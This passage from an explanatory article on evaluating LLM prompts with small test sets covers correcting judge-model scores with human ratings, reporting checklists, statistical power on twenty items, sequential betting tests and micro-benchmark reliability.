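Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 0.1 points on 200 items. On 30 of those items, chosen at random, human ratings show a gain of 0.6 and the judge's scores show 0.2. The judge's scores understate the gain by 0.4 on this sample, so the corrected gain for all 200 items is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the 0.4, which is estimated from only 30 items. Newer versions of the method also give the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the human ratings.

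The correction can reveal a real improvement as well as remove a false one. In a simulation by Arawjo, a new prompt makes a chatbot's feedback shorter and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favours longer feedback. On 60 items, the judge's scores put the new prompt 0.08 points behind. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 items under both prompts changes the estimate to a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with those ratings is 0.83, high enough for the judge to pass a routine check.

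The method works only if the team picks the sampled items at random, has people rate both prompts' answers to each one, and keeps these items separate from any it used to improve the judge. If the sample includes items used to improve the judge, the judge will look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

In evalstats, Arawjo's software, the comparison function requires at least 50 items for this correction. At least 15 need human ratings, and Arawjo recommends 30. The formula for the value of a judge shows why it has little to offer on twenty items:

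effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of items that people rated, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4. If people rated 15 of twenty items, a judge at that threshold would raise the effective number of rated items from 15 to 16.7. Rating the other five by hand gives 20 and requires no correction. The judge becomes valuable when people can rate only a small part of a large set. If they rated 50 of 1,000 items, the same judge would raise the effective number from 50 to about 81.

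### What the guidelines ask for

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues cited by Arawjo, found statistical tests in only 16% of 445 papers that introduce benchmarks.

The main guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, which Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. To develop it, they reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. After consulting 531 people, including doctors, researchers and journal editors, they settled on 12 items with 39 subitems.

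Several CHART items apply directly to a comparison of prompts. Researchers should describe how they developed their prompts, whether they ran each one in a separate chat session, how they chose the sample size and whether they checked that answers were reproducible. They should also report who rated the answers and whether the raters knew which chatbot had written them, and provide the full text of every answer.

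The history of the prompts matters because a report on the winner alone hides that it was selected from several. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for sorting support tickets and drew 5,000 random sets of twenty tickets from a pool of 120. The prompt with the highest score on a set was the wrong choice 43% of the time.

CHART has no item for the unit of analysis, confidence intervals or the detectable effect. A study could complete the whole checklist and still count three raters' scores on twenty answers as 60 observations. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which follows CHART, states that its unit of analysis is the individual chatbot response. This helps, but when several chatbots answer the same question, the analysis still has to match their responses by question.

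Outside medicine, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalising beyond what a benchmark covers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March, and guidance from an international group of government AI institutes still cited the draft version in July.

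The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to consider statistical power when choosing the number of items and to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Validation is necessary, but the six essay judges would probably have passed such a check, so the analysis has to include the human ratings too.

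### A reporting checklist

The examples below use the rise from 12 to 16 correct answers. Where ratings need different treatment, the examples also use the five-point ratings from the start of this section.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| **Item source** | Twenty questions drawn at random from last month's conversations, none of them used to write the prompt |
| **Unit of analysis** | The question (N = 20), with ratings averaged if several people scored each answer |
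| **Scoring** | One person, who did not know which prompt wrote each answer; no model judge |
| **Runs** | One run of each prompt, in the same session, with the model version, date and temperature |
| **Configurations tried** | The old prompt and one new prompt, with the full text of both |
| **Fixed and broken items** | 5 fixed, 1 broken, 11 right under both, 3 wrong under both. For ratings: 9 higher, 3 lower, 8 equal |
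| **Difference with interval** | +20 percentage points (95% interval −6 to +42). For ratings: +0.40 points (−0.01 to +0.81) |
| **Exact p-value and test** | 0.22, two-sided exact McNemar test. For ratings: 0.057, paired t-test |
| **Detectable effect** | About 46 percentage points with 80% power, if the prompt breaks 5% of questions. For ratings: about 0.58 points |
| **Item-level data** | A file with every question, both answers and every individual score |

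## When are twenty items enough?

Twenty items are enough to detect a very large improvement. They are often also enough to choose between two prompts when a wrong choice would do little harm. They are too few to support a claim that one prompt is 5 or 10 points better than another.

### Why large early gains suit small sets

Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start" for testing an AI agent. Early changes often have an obvious effect that a small set can reveal, and a team that waits until it has written hundreds of tasks has no tests in the meantime. An older Anthropic post, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), describes an agent that divides a research question among several copies of a model. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026) summarises the post's testing advice as starting with 20 representative queries, because a small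 prompt change might raise success from 30% to 80%. The DeepLearning.AI online lesson *evaluations (evals)* also uses about 20 invoices to check whether a model extracts due dates correctly.

The arithmetic supports this advice for gains of that size. If a new prompt fixes 55% of queries and breaks 5%, success rises from 30% to 80%, and the exact test on twenty items detects the improvement 85% of the time. If the prompt fixes 50% and breaks none, the test detects the improvement 98% of the time. The new prompt is unlikely to break much more than 5% of queries, because even if success under one prompt were independent of success under the other, it would break only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

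But many measured gains are far smaller than the 50-point example. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the average gain on new items was 5.2 points. Anthropic also says that more mature agents may need larger and more difficult test sets to detect smaller effects. A team that has already fixed its obvious problems will probably need such test sets.

### Choosing a prompt and making a claim

A team that has to use one of two prompts can simply pick the higher scorer. The better prompt scores higher far more often than it produces a significant result:

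| True gain | Better prompt scores higher | Tie | Worse prompt scores higher | Significant gain (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 48% | 20% | 32% | under 1% |
| 10 points | 78% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| 20 points | 94% | 4% | 2% | 20% |

The new prompt breaks 9% of questions in the first row and 5% in the others. The worse prompt is most likely to score higher when the two are nearly equal, and choosing it then lowers accuracy only slightly.

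Suppose half of a team's changes add 10 points and the other half subtract 10. If the team adopts a change only when it scores higher than the old prompt, it gains an average of about 3.4 points per change tested. It would gain 5 if it always knew which changes were good. If it waited for a significant result before adopting a change, it would gain less than 0.2, because it would reject nearly all of the good ones.

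Picking the higher scorer works well only if the changes being tested are reasonably good. If only one change in ten adds 10 points and the other nine each subtract 10, this rule does slightly worse than never changing anything.

Picking the higher-scoring prompt is reasonable when the prompts cost about the same to run, the team can easily switch back, and there are only a few plausible candidates. With many candidates, the winner is less likely to be the best, and luck inflates its score more.

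A higher score on twenty items is not enough when other people will rely on the result or a mistake would be expensive. Readers of a published comparison will take "the new prompt is better" as a finding about similar questions, and they may build on it for years. A company that retrains its staff around a new system can't quickly reverse the decision. For a safety claim, the average score may be the wrong measure, and twenty items can also miss dangerous answers. A prompt that gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten has a 12% chance of giving none on twenty items.

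### Screening first, then confirming

When twenty items are too few, a team can use them to decide which changes to test on more items. For example, it might continue only with changes that gain at least two items overall. This rule keeps 87% of changes that truly add 20 points and 60% of those that add 10. It also keeps about 22% of useless changes, if a fifth of the items flip.

Suppose a team has twenty changes, four of which add 20 points while the rest have no effect. Screening each change on twenty items takes 400 answers from the new prompts. About seven pass, and testing each of those on 51 fresh items takes another 357 answers, for a total of 757. Testing all twenty changes on 51 items would take 1,020.

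The saving of about a quarter requires the team to write 71 items instead of 51. The chance of detecting a 20-point gain also falls from roughly 80% to 69%, because a good change has to pass both stages. The final test has to leave out the first twenty items and, if several changes reach it, correct for multiple comparisons.

How much more testing is needed depends on the comparison. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) took completed results from several agent benchmarks and revealed them a few tasks at a time to find how many tasks a partial run needs to reach the same conclusion about two agents as the full benchmark. A partial run could also leave a comparison unresolved.

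Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it led to wrong conclusions in at most 5% of cases in each direction, represented all the main groups of tasks at least 95% of the time, and left no more than 25% of comparisons unresolved. A run meant only to show which agent scored higher needed 15% of the tasks to meet these conditions on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, but 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, a related programming benchmark, even 95% was not enough.

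The limit on unresolved comparisons matters because a method that decides only the easy cases can have a low error rate. Huang suggests allowing more unresolved cases during screening, because the team can then run the full test on them. The limit should be lower for deployment decisions, which usually need an answer. These results concern agreement with a finished benchmark, and Huang does not extend them to future tasks.

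### Harder items and closer reading

A team whose old prompt already passes most items can replace the easy ones with harder ones. Suppose a new prompt fixes half of the old prompt's failures and breaks nothing. If the old prompt passes 90% of items, the gain is 5 points, and the exact test on twenty items will detect it less than 0.1% of the time. If the old prompt passes only 40% because the items are harder, the gain is 30 points, and the test will detect it 58% of the time.

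However, the result no longer describes ordinary use. The 30-point gain applies to hard questions, and customers who mostly ask easy ones may notice very little. Hard items also take more care to write. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken, and recommends writing a reference solution to prove that each task is solvable.

Easy items can also hide progress. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because Qodo's own tests asked for short, single-attempt coding. Those tests did not measure the model's gains on longer tasks, so Qodo built a new set.

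Reading the answers to the flipped items, of which the running example has only six, takes much less work than writing new items. If all five corrected answers quote a refund policy that the old prompt lacked, they are much better evidence than the p-value alone. If the corrections have nothing to do with the new instructions, chance becomes a more likely explanation.

Reading can also expose scoring errors that adding more items would not correct. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

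In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the research agent, Willison quotes another example. Human testers noticed that early versions of the agent selected websites written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

People easily find explanations for random differences, so this kind of reading can mislead. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which items the new prompt should fix. Another is to run each flipped item five more times under each prompt. If the new prompt passes all five and the old one fails all five, the difference on that item is probably real, since an item with a 50% success rate under both would produce this pattern about once in a thousand times.

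### Adding items until the answer is clear

A team may want to start with twenty items and add more only if the result is unclear. Checking an ordinary p-value after each addition raises the false-alarm rate, so the team needs a *sequential test*, which accounts for the repeated checks.

One kind works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each flipped item before seeing whether it was fixed or broken. If the team bets as though five in six flips were fixes, each fix multiplies its money by 2 × 5/6 ≈ 1.67, and each break multiplies it by 2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33.

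If the prompt has no effect, fixes and breaks are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the team cannot expect to make money from the bets. Its chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. It can therefore check its total after every item and declare significance as soon as it reaches $20. In the running example, five fixes and one break leave it with about $4.29, so it would need more items.

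Statisticians call this approach testing with *e-values*. It is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that the two are equivalent if Wald's test has no lower limit for accepting "no effect".

A bet on five in six works poorly if the true share of fixes is very different. Kotawala therefore divides the dollar equally among 98 bets, covering shares from 1% to 99% except 50%. Dividing it among all possible shares gives almost the same result and a simple formula:

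money = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, m))

The symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for the exact test, with n flipped items and m the smaller of the fixed and broken counts. For five fixes and one break, the team has 64 / (7 × 6) ≈ $1.52. Reaching $20 takes more fixes than a single exact test does:

| Broken items | Fixed items needed, single test | Fixed items needed, betting test |
|---|---|---|
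| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |

In the earlier example, a prompt fixes 25% of questions and breaks 5%. If fixes and breaks arrive in exactly that ratio, the team has about $17 after 18 flips, and one more fix raises that to $27. Getting 19 flips takes about 63 items, compared with 51 for a single test planned in advance.

Kotawala simulated two pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 2.4 and 7.8 points. The betting test needed 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items on average as a fixed test with 80% power, but it detected the difference in 97% to 100% of the simulations. If the new prompt has no effect, the money will probably never reach $20, so the team needs a limit on how many items it is willing to write.

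Planning the looks in advance reduces the number of extra items they require. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials called *group sequential testing*. A team using this method fixes the number of looks, adds a batch of items before each one, and tests all the results so far against the same strict threshold. With five looks, the threshold is a p-value of about 0.016, and the largest possible sample is about 23% bigger than for a single test with the same power. If the effect is as large as planned, the test usually ends before the last look.

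Arviv and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pairs of leading models that answer questions about images, using a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically needed the full benchmark. A team can also stop when the difference is clearly within an equivalence margin, or when a useful gain has become unlikely.

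The sequential method distinguished 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples distinguished 55%. Much of that advantage presumably comes from extra data, because the sequential method could continue far beyond 1,200 examples. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed test has more power per example. Their method also uses a bell-curve approximation and starts with 600 examples, so the betting test is a better choice for a team that starts with twenty.

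### Can a well-chosen subset replace a large benchmark?

tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method by Polo and colleagues, is meant to predict a model's score on a large benchmark from a small subset of its items. It uses the answers of earlier models to group similar items, then keeps one item from near the centre of each group.

Accurate score predictions can still put two close configurations in the wrong order. If each prediction is typically off by 3 points, the predicted order can easily be wrong when the true gap is 2 points. The errors cancel only if the subset overrates or underrates both configurations by the same amount.

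Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the smallest score gap at which a subset of a benchmark ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. This standard is easier to meet than statistical significance because it only requires picking the better model. For tinyBenchmarks on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the gap was 16 points with 10 items, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000.

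Careful selection helped at the smallest sizes. With 10 items from MMLU, the gap was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for items picked at random. Another method, Anchor Points, had a gap of 3.5 points with 10 items from MMLU-Pro. By about 250 items, random selection was competitive with both methods.

Models of similar size were harder to separate. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs scored within 5 points of each other. With 25 items, none of the methods could reliably order pairs that close.

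In their main experiments, Yauney and colleagues also chose the items using the results of 300 other models on the full benchmark, which a team with twenty questions of its own doesn't have. Even with such results, changing the prompt might affect items differently than changing the model does. If earlier models always passed or failed two questions together, the subset may contain only one of them, but adding the refund policy to the prompt may affect the two differently.

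In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on smaller benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion. A subset can preserve the overall ranking of many models but reverse the order of two with close scores. They consider such subsets useful for screening and repeated checks during development, but recommend leaving a comparison unresolved when the subset cannot reliably separate the two models.
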